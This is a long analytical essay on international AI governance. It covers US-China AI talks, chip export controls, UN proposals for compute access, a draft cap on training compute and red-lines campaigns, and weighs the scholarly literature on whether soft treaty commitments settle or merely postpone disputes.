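The next session of the AI dialogue was due in November, and the governments set it for the 27th. Officials were preparing it as part of the trade consultations and had discussed the agenda and participants in several rounds, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. It is unclear whether the session took place that day.

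Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to the Russian report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (AiF, 2026). In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) described how the United States was cutting back the summit's agenda and presented the summit as a setting for the two leaders to meet. They are expected to discuss trade, specifically the planned tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the truce. The guardrails could also come up, but Trump has given no date for them.

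The new US Congress, which takes office in January, may make the chip dispute harder to negotiate. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that Democrats have signalled they will press the administration to enforce or restore strict controls on advanced chips. The administration can now offer China more licences on its own authority. If Congress wrote the controls into law, a president would have to persuade Congress before trading them for concessions.

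### Who would pay for access to compute

For many developing countries, having hardly any chips is a more pressing problem than the rivalry over the best ones. In its September 2024 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI noted that none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. It recommended a Global Fund for AI, which would collect money, computing time and other resources from governments and companies and share them among countries that lacked their own. A laboratory in Nairobi that wanted to adapt a language model to Swahili, for example, could apply for computing time it could not afford to buy.

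Later that month UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which did not create the fund. They asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for building AI capacity, taking the recommendation into account, and to submit them to the General Assembly. This deferred the proposal and softened it from a fund with money to distribute to a list of options to consider. Making the options voluntary reassured rich countries that they would not have to pay.

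António Guterres, the Secretary-General, submitted his options in 2025 and kept campaigning for a fund. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he named a target of $3 billion. By July, almost two years after the recommendation, governments still had not decided whether to create the fund, and the proposal was on hold until the Assembly's next session.

Few governments object openly to helping poorer countries use AI, so the obstacle is more likely to be who pays and on what terms. In Geneva, the EU's statement stressed human rights, while the statement by the Group of 77 and China left them out. If European governments contributed to a fund, they would probably want conditions on its use, such as a ban on using the computing time for mass surveillance. This would reopen the disagreement over human rights, which the talks on access have so far avoided. EJIL: Talk! links universal access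 to governments' ability to set conditions on it, but whose conditions would apply remains unsettled.

It is also unclear whether a fund would treat China as a donor, a recipient or neither. China speaks alongside the developing countries in the Group's statements, but it has one of the world's two largest AI industries. Climate negotiators left a similar question open with the line that developed countries "should take the lead".

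This dispute keeps returning to the UN General Assembly unresolved. Meanwhile, American export law affects the supply of compute more directly than anything the UN has agreed. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, all members of the Group of 77, because Washington suspects that chips sold there may end up elsewhere. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the companies meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor.

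The same rule also helps some countries by formally repealing the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Washington never enforced the Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how much advanced computing power most countries could import. Washington made both decisions without giving the countries they affect a vote.

### A cap on training compute

No intergovernmental text described so far limits the compute that a developer may use to train a model or requires governments to monitor it. Some laws use a compute threshold to trigger other duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must then notify the European Commission and assess the model's risks, but it may still train a larger one. In the United States, a 2023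 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until Trump revoked it in January 2025.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, contains a draft treaty that would go much further. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's figure, and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would track AI chips and supervise any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to make evasion difficult. They would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

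This resembles the "shall limit" clause in the invented treaty from the first section, and its ceiling is low enough to give it real depth, since companies have already trained many models above it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and that better methods of developing AI could undermine the agreement. If a future method produced a dangerous model with a hundredth of today's compute, a permitted training run could become as risky as a prohibited one.

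Export controls affect who can train the largest models but not how large those models can become, although they are sometimes seen as a step towards a size limit. As a rough estimate, an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice. At this rate 750 chips, the approximate limit in the November rule, would take about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ operations and about 13 months to reach 10²⁵. A Chinese company could therefore stay within the American limit at a single data centre and still exceed the treaty's worldwide cap in less than six weeks. An American company would face no limit under the controls.

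The November rule creates a little of the monitoring that a cap would need. Exporters must keep records showing that foreign data centres check who owns their customers, and must treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. But the records cover customers, not training runs, and are meant to help enforce American export controls. A treaty would require monitoring what the chips were computing, in American data centres as well as foreign ones, and sharing at least some of the results with China.

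None of the four outcomes fits this dispute yet, because governments have not had a formal proposal to soften or postpone. Some politicians want one, including US Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who has called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reported. Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. That would rule out a shared cap on training, even if China agreed to it, unless his "joint guardrails" turn out to mean more than he has said.

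## The case that softer commitments help states settle their differences

Scholars who defend soft commitments argue that states often fail to agree, or to keep an agreement, for reasons other than opposed interests. A government may lack the means to comply, fear losing control over its own policy, or not know whether a rule would help or hurt it. A soft commitment gives it time to deal with these problems, whereas a binding rule might drive it away. Most of the AI disputes described so far have come back unchanged or moved elsewhere, which seems to count against soft commitments, but the talks only began in 2023 and these scholars usually have slower processes in mind.

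### Governments that cannot comply

Abram Chayes, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former Air Force official, made the best-known version of this argument in *On Compliance* (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They held that governments usually mean to keep the treaties they sign, because they help draft the text, which therefore normally suits them to some degree, and because reconsidering every obligation from scratch would waste their officials' time. They attributed most failures to comply to unclear wording, a lack of money or expertise, and the time it takes to change an economy, and few to deliberate cheating.

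The managerial view of compliance treats a broken promise as a problem to manage rather than an offence to punish. Suppose a small country has promised to test advanced AI models before companies sell them there, but it has nobody who can run the tests. A fine would leave it poorer and still without testers. A facilitative process could send experts, clarify which models the promise covers and check on progress a year later. Critics reply that compliance looks good mainly because most treaties require little.

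The managerial view supports help and consultation more than it supports vague drafting, since the Chayeses counted unclear wording among the causes of failure. Kassab and Zaki (2020), in *Agree to Disagree*, examined whether vagueness can nevertheless be useful when governments differ in administrative capacity. In their model of an environmental treaty, each government chooses a policy somewhere between what it would do alone and what full cooperation would require. The weight it gives to cooperation is

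γ = ar / (1 + ar)

where *a* is the precision of the text, from 0 to 1, and *r* is how much the government cares about its reputation abroad relative to opinion at home. If the text is completely vague, *a* is 0 and so is γ, and the government carries on as before, because no policy would clearly breach the treaty. If the text is fully precise and the government cares equally about both audiences, γ is one half. A government of average capacity then moves halfway towards the cooperative policy.

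Vagueness makes an agreement less effective but may attract more members. In the model, it attracts more members only when countries' capacities are spread evenly or are mostly low. If most countries are capable, a precise text attracts more of them, because each joins partly to hold the others to a higher standard.

Kassab and Zaki looked at which countries had ratified five ozone and climate agreements between 1980 and 2018. They scored each text's vagueness on six criteria, including numerical targets, monitoring and sanctions. Vaguer texts had fewer ratifications. In their fullest statistical model, a one-point rise in vagueness was also associated with about 3% higher carbon dioxide emissions.

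Both results are weak evidence against vague wording. Kassab and Zaki gave each country a vagueness score by multiplying an agreement's score by one if the country had ratified it and by zero if it had not, so the score already depended on the ratification decisions they wanted to explain. The emissions result loses statistical significance in a simpler version of the model, and two of the five agreements concern ozone, not carbon dioxide.

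Two earlier studies that they summarise are more favourable to softening. Bernauer and colleagues examined 211 global environmental treaties and found that precise obligations deterred states from ratifying, while clear monitoring and enforcement provisions did not. Mohrenberg and colleagues found that treaties with a fund attracted more members, particularly when contributions were voluntary. The second finding gives some support to the UN's decision to seek voluntary financing for AI capacity, although countries that join because of a fund still need somebody to pay into it.

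### Why a state might prefer weak wording

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), rejected the idea that a soft agreement is just a failed attempt at a hard one. They define hard law as law that is binding and precise and gives some body the authority to interpret and apply it. An agreement weaker in any of these respects is softer law.

Abbott and Snidal argued that states often have good reasons to choose softer commitments. Hard law takes longer to negotiate and may need a legislature's approval. It also reduces a government's control over its own decisions, which governments mind most in matters of security. A softer text lets states with different interests cooperate where they can and revise the arrangement as they learn more. It can lead to harder law later, but Abbott and Snidal thought it could also be the better choice in its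 own right.

The New Delhi declaration fits the first part of this argument well, since a binding text would almost certainly have lost American support. But nothing the United States has said since suggests that the declaration brought it any closer to the other signatories.

Soft agreements can also have more force than their wording suggests. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2011) argued that states sometimes deliberately leave penalties out of a treaty, to keep it flexible or to accommodate very different members, while understanding that punishment remains possible. For example, the United States and China would hardly need a penalty clause in an AI agreement, since each could retaliate with tariffs or export controls.

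Ambiguity may also help negotiators reach an agreement. In *When is 'Enough' Enough*, Troitskiy argues that unclear wording on an important point can help close a negotiation and can even form the basis of a workable solution. His cases are the 1990 talks about NATO's future borders, the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine and the Iran nuclear deal. These cases also suggest that closing the talks can leave the dispute unsettled. Governments still argue about what Western leaders promised Moscow in 1990, Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the United States left the Iran deal in 2018. Ambiguity did not prevent these outcomes, though it was hardly their only cause.

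### Putting a rule on trial

States may also hesitate because they do not know how the benefits of a rule would be split among them. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, built a model in which states sign an agreement for a limited time, learn from experience who gains, and renegotiate. The more uncertain they are about the split, the more useful a short agreement period becomes.

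Suppose states A and B are considering a common rule for testing AI models. They expect it to bring them a combined $10 billion a year, but they don't know whose companies would adapt better. Either A would gain $12 billion a year and B would lose $2 billion, or the reverse. Both states think the two outcomes are equally likely, and neither can afford a lasting loss.

If the rule is permanent and the two states plan for 20 years, the unlucky state loses 40. Both therefore refuse, even though together they would have gained 200. If they adopt the rule for only five years, the unlucky state loses at most 10 before they meet again. By then both know who gains, and the gainer offers to pay the other 7 a year to keep the rule. Each then gains 5 a year after the payment, or 75 over the remaining 15 years.

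| Result over 20 years ($ billion) | Permanent rule | Five-year trial, then payments |
|---|---|---|
| State that the rule favours | 240 | 60 + 75 = 135 |
| State that the rule hurts | −40 | −10 + 75 = 65 |
| Average of the two | 100 | 100 |

The trial makes the worst case bearable, so two cautious governments can accept a rule that they would otherwise reject, even though the trial does not raise the rule's average value. The state that gains has a reason to pay the other to stay, because it gets nothing if the other leaves. Any payment between 2 and 12 makes both better off than having no rule, and a payment of 7 splits the benefit evenly.

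Renegotiation is less useful when chance events, which Koremenos calls noise, hide the rule's effects. Suppose that unrelated events also push A's yearly result up or down, with a standard deviation of 10. After one year, A would have about a one in four chance of misjudging whether the rule favoured it. After five years, that chance would fall to about one in 17. A trial has to be long enough for the parties to learn how the rule affects them, but short enough that the losing party can bear the loss.

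*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) describes how a limited term helped states agree on the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which set export quotas to raise and steady the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted room to do so. Both sides could sign because the agreement would expire. Members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the first agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 one. The dispute over shares came back each time, as everyone had expected, but members kept cooperating and adjusted the shares as the market changed.

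Most of the 234 agreements that Koremenos drew at random from the UN's treaty collection had an end date. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2016) puts the share at over 80% for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones. In a 2005 test on a random sample, Koremenos found that states used end dates more often when uncertainty was greater, and less often when end dates were more burdensome. This is good evidence about why states choose end dates, but it does not show how often renegotiation settles the underlying dispute.

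Governments can also exaggerate their uncertainty. Thompson (2010), in *Rational design in motion*, used negotiating records to check whether uncertainty explained the flexible design of the climate treaties. It largely did for the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. States set emissions targets in five-year periods so they could revise them, and every delegation's proposal included reviews based on new science. But Saudi Arabia, Iran and Kuwait, all oil exporters, cited the same uncertainty as a reason to delay the negotiations. Later changes to the rules owed more to bargaining power and states' efforts to get a better deal. A government that calls an AI rule premature may also be unsure about the risks, or it may not want a rule at all.

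Learning who gains can also end an agreement. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models a deal that favours one of two parties, but neither knows which. Either can leave at any time, and the model has no side payments. A party leaves once it is convinced that the deal favours the other, so every such agreement eventually breaks down. If the public benefits as long as the agreement lasts, slow rulings and ambiguous terms can be an advantage because they delay this discovery.

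Bowen and colleagues use the World Trade Organization's appeals body as their real-world example. It had to rule on when countries could impose certain protective tariffs, although the rules were unclear. The United States kept losing these cases and disabled the body in 2019. In their model, ambiguity helps as long as the parties leave it unresolved, whereas in Koremenos's model it helps because the parties will resolve it. This difference depends largely on whether the winner can compensate the loser.

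The members learned from the coffee quotas while the quotas were in force. A dialogue on AI would not put any rule into effect. After five annual sessions, governments would know each other's opinions better, but they would have no experience of who gains or loses under a common testing rule. Koremenos's argument therefore supports adopting a temporary rule more strongly than it supports postponing one.

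### What trade committees settled after the signing

Biffi (2025), in *Balancing Sovereignty and Cooperation*, notes that explaining why states choose soft commitments does not show that these commitments later bring them closer. The paper tries to fill this gap with evidence from trade. Many trade agreements leave difficult questions about product standards to joint committees, which negotiate after the agreement is in force. Biffi calls this "deferred contracting". For example, the EU and Canada kept limits on pesticide residues in food out of their trade agreement and discussed them in quieter talks afterwards.

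Biffi used data on product regulations in 90 countries from 1995 to 2020. For each country and year, he counted the rules covering each of 96 product families, condensed the counts into a single score, and measured the distance between the scores of two countries. He then compared pairs of countries whose agreements provided more than average for committees and similar procedures with pairs whose agreements provided less. This method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed after signing, which cancels out constant differences between the groups. He also weighted the pairs to make the two groups' earlier histories similar.

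Over the six years after signing, the distance between countries with more of these procedures fell by about 5% relative to the other signatories. The effect became statistically significant only in the third year. Countries with more committees converged by up to 8%, and those with fewer by up to 4%, compared with pairs that had no trade agreement.

The effects are modest, but the average distance between countries worldwide grew by about 1% over roughly the same period. They should be treated with some caution because Biffi's working paper gives the number of country pairs as 90, 190 and 283 in different places. The score also reflects how many rules a country has for each type of product, not what the rules require, so two countries could look similar on it and still reject each other's beef.

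The EU-Japan agreement, in force since February 2019, shows more clearly what the committees do. Its text said only that an importer "should" apply its food import conditions consistently across the exporter's whole territory. Japan went on assessing products from each EU country separately, which slowed imports and suited its farm lobby. EU officials complained at the first meeting of the food safety committee in October 2019 and kept raising the issue. By 2021 the EU was reporting progress on some beef products, and Japan later stopped responding to local bird flu outbreaks by banning poultry from the entire EU.

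Japan pressed the EU to lift restrictions on food from the area around the Fukushima nuclear plant, and the EU did so in 2023. Biffi doesn't claim that either side traded one concession for the other. Japan had still not fully simplified its procedures when he wrote, so the committee settled some of the dispute and kept working on the rest.

His explanation for this success limits what it can show about rival powers. The two governments already wanted more trade than some groups at home would accept. Once legislatures had ratified the agreement, farm lobbies and campaigners lost much of their power to block concessions, which officials could then make in meetings that few people followed. The committees helped governments bypass domestic opponents, but they did not have to reconcile governments that wanted opposite things, as the United States and China do on advanced chips. Many of the committees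 could also make decisions, whereas the US-China dialogue on AI is mandated only to exchange views.

### Where the argument fits the AI talks

De Mooij makes a related case for the UN's Global Dialogue in his September article for the Center on International Cooperation. The G7, the OECD and the AI summits already bring governments together, but in his view only the UN combines universal membership with formal equality between countries. He expects the months between sessions to determine whether broad participation leads to a common political understanding. Amodei's proposal to the Security Council also takes one step at a time. It would postpone the wider disputes, but the ban it proposes on AI-made biological weapons would be a hard commitment.

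A soft commitment can lead to a settlement only if the governments already want a common result. This is doubtful for shared risk thresholds, because the United States objects to global governance itself rather than to an unclear or costly version of it. Soft commitments are better suited to access to compute, because many poorer countries want to build AI capacity but lack the means. This is the problem the managerial view describes, though technical advice does little to make up for a lack of chips.

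When uncertainty is the obstacle, states also need a temporary rule whose results both sides can observe, and the winner must be able to compensate the loser. Unlike coffee quotas, a lead in military AI is not easy to divide. If Washington believes that advanced chips would strengthen China's army, it is hard to see what Beijing could offer in return. Someone must also have the authority to turn what the parties learn into a decision, and neither side should be able to make the outcome irrelevant while they wait.

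The US-China incident channel comes closest to meeting these conditions. Both governments say they want it, neither has to give up a technological lead to use it, and much of the remaining work, such as deciding which incidents count, is technical. Officials could adopt provisional answers for a year and revise them after a few real alerts. But the two governments would first have to authorize them to decide, and the published lists from September do not include that authority.

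## The case that softer commitments only postpone the dispute

Governments keep most of their international promises, and proponents of the managerial view take this as a sign that consultation and help work. Some political scientists accept that record but argue that states comply because the promises require little of them. A later historical study suggests that the promises require so little partly because powerful governments sometimes join talks to keep the result weak.

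### Easy promises and hard ones

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, imagine a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than they used to, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts about as many mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But orchestras that rehearse less tend to choose easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. So high compliance could mean that states honor even demanding treaties, or just that they avoid signing them.

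To tell these apart, we need to know an agreement's depth. Downs and colleagues used a model to show why deeper agreements need more enforcement. In their example, two states each charge tariffs of 100% and consider equal cuts. Larger cuts benefit both, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. The treaty holds only if a cheater would lose at least as much from punishment as it gained by cheating. A 5% cut holds if the other state would stop cooperating for two periods after a breach. Even a threat never to cooperate again can support a cut of only about 37%.

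Suppose two governments agree that AI companies will wait a month for safety tests before each release. The agreement is worth $1 billion a year to each government, and a government that secretly lets its companies skip the wait gains $1 billion. Suspending the agreement for a year would cancel that gain. A cap on training compute might be worth $5 billion a year to each government, but a government that secretly broke it might gain $50 billion. To deter that, the other government would have to threaten a ten-year suspension, which would cost both of them $50 billion, so the cheater might not believe the threat.

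Downs and colleagues count retaliation by individual states as enforcement, along with courts and penalty clauses, and suspect that retaliation is often more effective. Their view is therefore compatible with Koremenos's point about treaties without penalty clauses.

Evidence for this view comes from arms control and trade. The SALT II arms agreement of 1979 limited missile launchers but left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%, so the United States and the Soviet Union could comply while expanding their arsenals. Under the old trade agreement, the GATT, a government could veto a ruling against it. When members agreed on deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it. But strong enforcement can also drive a powerful state away, as it did when the United States disabled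 the WTO's appeals body.

From 1954 an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran to many times the legal limit. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could also check a tank far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean, so the case does not show how much of the improvement came from the threat of detention.

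The European Community subsidised oilseed producers and the United States restricted sugar imports in violation of trade rules, though both had the capacity to comply. Downs and colleagues attribute such violations mainly to pressure from domestic interest groups, and unclear rules hardly explain these two.

Downs and colleagues concede some difficult cases, such as the treaties that reduced nuclear and conventional forces at the end of the Cold War, which made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement. They doubt that these cuts were as deep as they look, because the Soviet system that had built up the weapons was collapsing. That explanation is less convincing for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The explanation also exposes a weakness in their theory. Depth depends on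 what states would have done without the treaty, which nobody can observe, so defenders of the theory can call any treaty that succeeds without enforcement shallow. Downs and colleagues also accept that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

The argument by Downs and colleagues undermines compliance as evidence that states have settled a dispute. The United States can keep every promise in the New Delhi declaration while "totally" rejecting global governance of AI. But a shallow agreement might do no harm, and Downs and colleagues do not object to such agreements in themselves. To show that softening prolongs a dispute, one would have to show that the soft agreement took the place of something stronger.

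### How the major powers steered the talks on napalm and landmines

The political scientist Giovanni Mantilla found that governments deliberately weakened the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons during the 1968–1980 talks that produced it. For *Deflective Cooperation* (2023), he studied records of the talks in the archives of Britain, the United States, France, Mexico and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which hosted part of the negotiations. He also interviewed former diplomats, including Hans Blix, who had led the Swedish delegation.

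Deflective cooperation is his term for what governments do when they dislike a proposal but fear the embarrassment of rejecting it. They join the negotiations, appear constructive and steer the talks towards a weak agreement, which he calls a face-saving institution.

Sweden and Mexico led a coalition of mostly non-aligned countries that wanted to ban weapons such as napalm, landmines and cluster bombs. The United States was using napalm in Vietnam, and neither superpower wanted to give up weapons it found useful. But the coalition had the votes. In 1972 the UN General Assembly adopted a Swedish-led resolution by 81 votes to 3, with 22 abstentions that included the major Western powers. Both superpowers were competing for the support of newly independent states, so openly opposing a humanitarian cause would have been costly. They and their allies then used several methods to weaken the proposal:

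1. They split the issue off. Governments were revising the laws of war at a conference that could take decisions by vote. In 1973 Sweden accepted an American proposal to discuss weapons at separate meetings of experts, which Mantilla considers the coalition's critical mistake.
2. They softened the mandate. The experts could discuss and analyse but not decide. Britain accepted even this only "in the interest of avoiding something worse".
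3. They reduced attendance. The experts met in Lucerne and Lugano, away from Geneva, where poorer countries already had diplomats. About 45 delegations came, compared with 125 at the main conference. The Red Cross seems to have chosen the cities initially to save money, but a British document noted that the real case against Geneva "cannot be stated openly".
4. They cast doubt on the evidence. Western governments produced their own studies to contest Swedish research on the injuries these weapons caused, and insisted that it was too early for firm conclusions.
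5. They offered milder rules. Britain drafted restrictions on landmines, while Canada and the Netherlands drafted some on incendiary weapons. Western governments also embraced a Swiss proposal to ban weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, which reportedly no state possessed.
6. They avoided votes. They could not obtain a formal consensus rule, but they secured a gentleman's agreement to make every effort to reach consensus.

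The two superpowers worked together on this despite the Cold War. In 1974 a Soviet delegate approached the Americans about coordinating tactics. Three years later David Hughes-Morgan, a negotiator for the British Ministry of Defence, wrote that his side should ideally be "thoroughly hypocritical", appearing to help while making sure nothing was achieved.

The 1980 convention banned the undetectable fragments, restricted mines and booby traps, and prohibited the use of incendiary weapons against civilians, but it provided no way to verify or enforce these rules. The coalition still won some concessions. A week before the talks ended, the United States accepted wider protection for civilians from incendiary weapons, and the Soviet Union followed. Mexico obtained a review conference, which kept the subject out of a smaller disarmament forum that the superpowers controlled.

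Mantilla's study is persuasive about motives because it relies on what officials wrote in private. It shows that deflection happens and, in some detail, how, but not how common it is. Mantilla developed the theory from this one case, so the case cannot also test it, and he chose a convention already known for its weakness. He suggests that the Copenhagen climate accord and perhaps the Paris Agreement are also cases of deflection, but he did not trace those negotiations through archives. His evidence about the Soviet Union comes mainly from Western documents.

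The theory fits the current American position on AI rather poorly, because deflection involves pretending to cooperate and the United States states its opposition openly. It might fit China's request for a global framework better, but it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a government wants such a framework or only wants credit for proposing it. The UN dialogue's mandate to discuss but not negotiate resembles the experts' mandate in Lucerne, although governments could have chosen it for more innocent reasons.

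### The end-of-2026 deadline for AI red lines

In September 2025 two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. More than 300 prominent figures support it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". National regulators would license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate would check compliance.

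The campaign leaves the exact list of red lines to scientists and diplomats. Its examples include giving AI control over nuclear launches and building systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorization. In the terms Downs and colleagues use, these differ greatly in depth. The United States and China have already agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, so the first red line would require little of them. The second could block leading developers from something they may want to do, and would need much stronger enforcement. The campaign calls red lines the lowest common denominator on which states can agree, but an agreement limited to what rivals already accept might include only red lines that require little change.

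The campaign hoped that the New Delhi summit would endorse initial red lines and that the Geneva dialogue would summarise a clear set of them, but neither did. It also proposed, for the end of 2026, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement by willing states to launch talks on a treaty. The campaign's main demand was a finished agreement with working enforcement, but either of these steps would only start a negotiation, so even a campaign against delay had planned to leave the hardest part until later.

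On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call that 22 political leaders endorsed, including those of Canada, Germany and Australia. They want mandatory tests before AI models are released, and they ask UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The call is not binding and specifies no technical thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

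Two months later António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He was speaking at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November. His first request to states was to "begin discussions", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. An enforceable global agreement was therefore no longer realistic by the red-lines deadline, which was less than six weeks away. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the new date.

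Others have also pressed for firmer action. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines in a speech to the Human Rights Council (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). The lawyers Koh and Walton argue that technology executives' warnings require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI (*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, 2026). After the Security Council briefing, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, responded to leaders' speeches at the UN that week. He welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wrote that the situation required practical solutions (*Statement*, 2026).

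The red-lines campaign is dissatisfied with voluntary promises and wants states to enforce the thresholds that companies promised in Seoul. But it does not accuse governments of using the AI summits to avoid rules, and it cites the summits as signs that governments see a need to cooperate. Britain's complaint about the Paris statement was one of the clearest criticisms of the summit series.

### Was a stronger agreement possible?

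Defenders of a soft agreement can reply that it did not take the place of a stronger one, because none was available. This is plausible for any AI treaty that needs American consent. If the United States would have rejected every binding text, the New Delhi declaration did not prevent a treaty.

But a weak proposal can also help defeat a stronger one. In 1977 Mexico proposed a permanent international commission to review weapons, and the proposal passed in committee. The Western powers and the Soviet Union responded with a milder resolution calling for another conference. In the full conference, Mexico's proposal won 59 votes to 32 but failed because it needed two thirds. It would have passed if two opponents had changed sides, though the superpowers might have ignored the commission.

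States that want stronger rules could also go ahead without the others. Downs and colleagues suggest that a smaller group can sometimes agree on deeper commitments by leaving out states that are likely to break them. A group without the United States and China would have little direct control over the companies that train the most advanced AI models, but it could still control access to its own markets. French President Emmanuel Macron made a similar proposal in a video message to the Barbados summit, arguing that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they can sell in a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed the call. Denying market access, like detaining oil tankers, would punish a company without requiring its home government to cooperate. It would work less well against a company that could earn enough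 elsewhere or that kept its most dangerous model for internal use.

Another reply is that states sometimes put face-saving bodies to better use later. Mantilla himself regards them as compromises that can keep an issue alive and attract new pressure for reform. The 1980 convention gave every member a place to raise conventional weapons again. But members kept working by consensus, which frustrated supporters of a landmine ban so much that they negotiated the 1997 Ottawa treaty outside the convention. The weak agreement may have helped by giving them something to organise against. Still, the ban came seventeen years after the convention, and a similar wait after the Bletchley summit would last until 2040.

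### Telling deflection from an honest failure to agree

Observers cannot tell from a weak agreement alone why it is weak. Governments may have tried to find a rule and failed, or some may have worked to prevent one. The best evidence would be the instructions governments gave their delegates, but they can keep those secret for decades. Until the instructions are released, observers have to rely mostly on how governments behave.

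| Evidence | Deflection | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|
| Private instructions | Prevent a rule while appearing helpful | Seek a rule within certain limits |
| Response when others meet an objection | Raises a new objection | Accepts the rule or moves closer to it |
| Position on the mandate | Resists any power to decide | Accepts a date for a decision, even while opposing some options |
| Counterproposal | Prohibits only what nobody plans to do | Would cost its sponsor something |
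| Conduct at home | Does nothing similar | Adopts parts of the rule without waiting |

No single sign in the table is conclusive. A government that sincerely wants a common rule may still refuse to act alone because its companies would lose business to foreign rivals. Several signs together would be more convincing, particularly if the government's objections kept changing.

China would give better evidence of its sincerity by offering to impose a specific limit on its own developers than by requesting another framework. The leaders who signed the September call could require safety tests in their own markets now. Trump's "joint guardrails" would mean more if they ruled out something an American or Chinese company was planning to do.

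The General Assembly could respond to Guterres by creating a body with the power to draft rules and a deadline for finishing them, or it could arrange further discussions. Support for further discussions would not prove that a government was deflecting, because even governments that sincerely wanted rules would have to accept whatever mandate the United States would tolerate if they wanted consensus.

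## The case for managing a disagreement without settling it

Most defenders and critics of soft commitments assume that states should end up with a common rule, but others disagree. If states neither need nor want one, a dialogue should be judged by whether it keeps the dispute from doing damage, not by whether it produces a rule.

The US government takes this view because it thinks a global rule for AI would be harmful. Many security analysts do not object to rules as such, but they expect the rivalry between Washington and Beijing to last and want to stop accidents from turning into conflicts.

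### Why Washington wants talks that stay talks

The American case rests partly on who has the right to make rules. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf", Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September, according to MeriTalk, and he advised other governments to do the same for their own people. He also thought a global scheme would be premature. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand", he said, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

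In New Delhi in February, Kratsios argued that bureaucracy and centralised control would spoil the benefits of adopting AI. He defined "real AI sovereignty", The Telegraph India reported, as owning and using the best available technology without first trying to build everything at home, and that definition suits a country that sells the technology.

Donald Trump's reasons have more to do with competition. In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need careful management, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) notes his warning that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

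The administration does not oppose all cooperation. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but was talking to allies about joint responses to some security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

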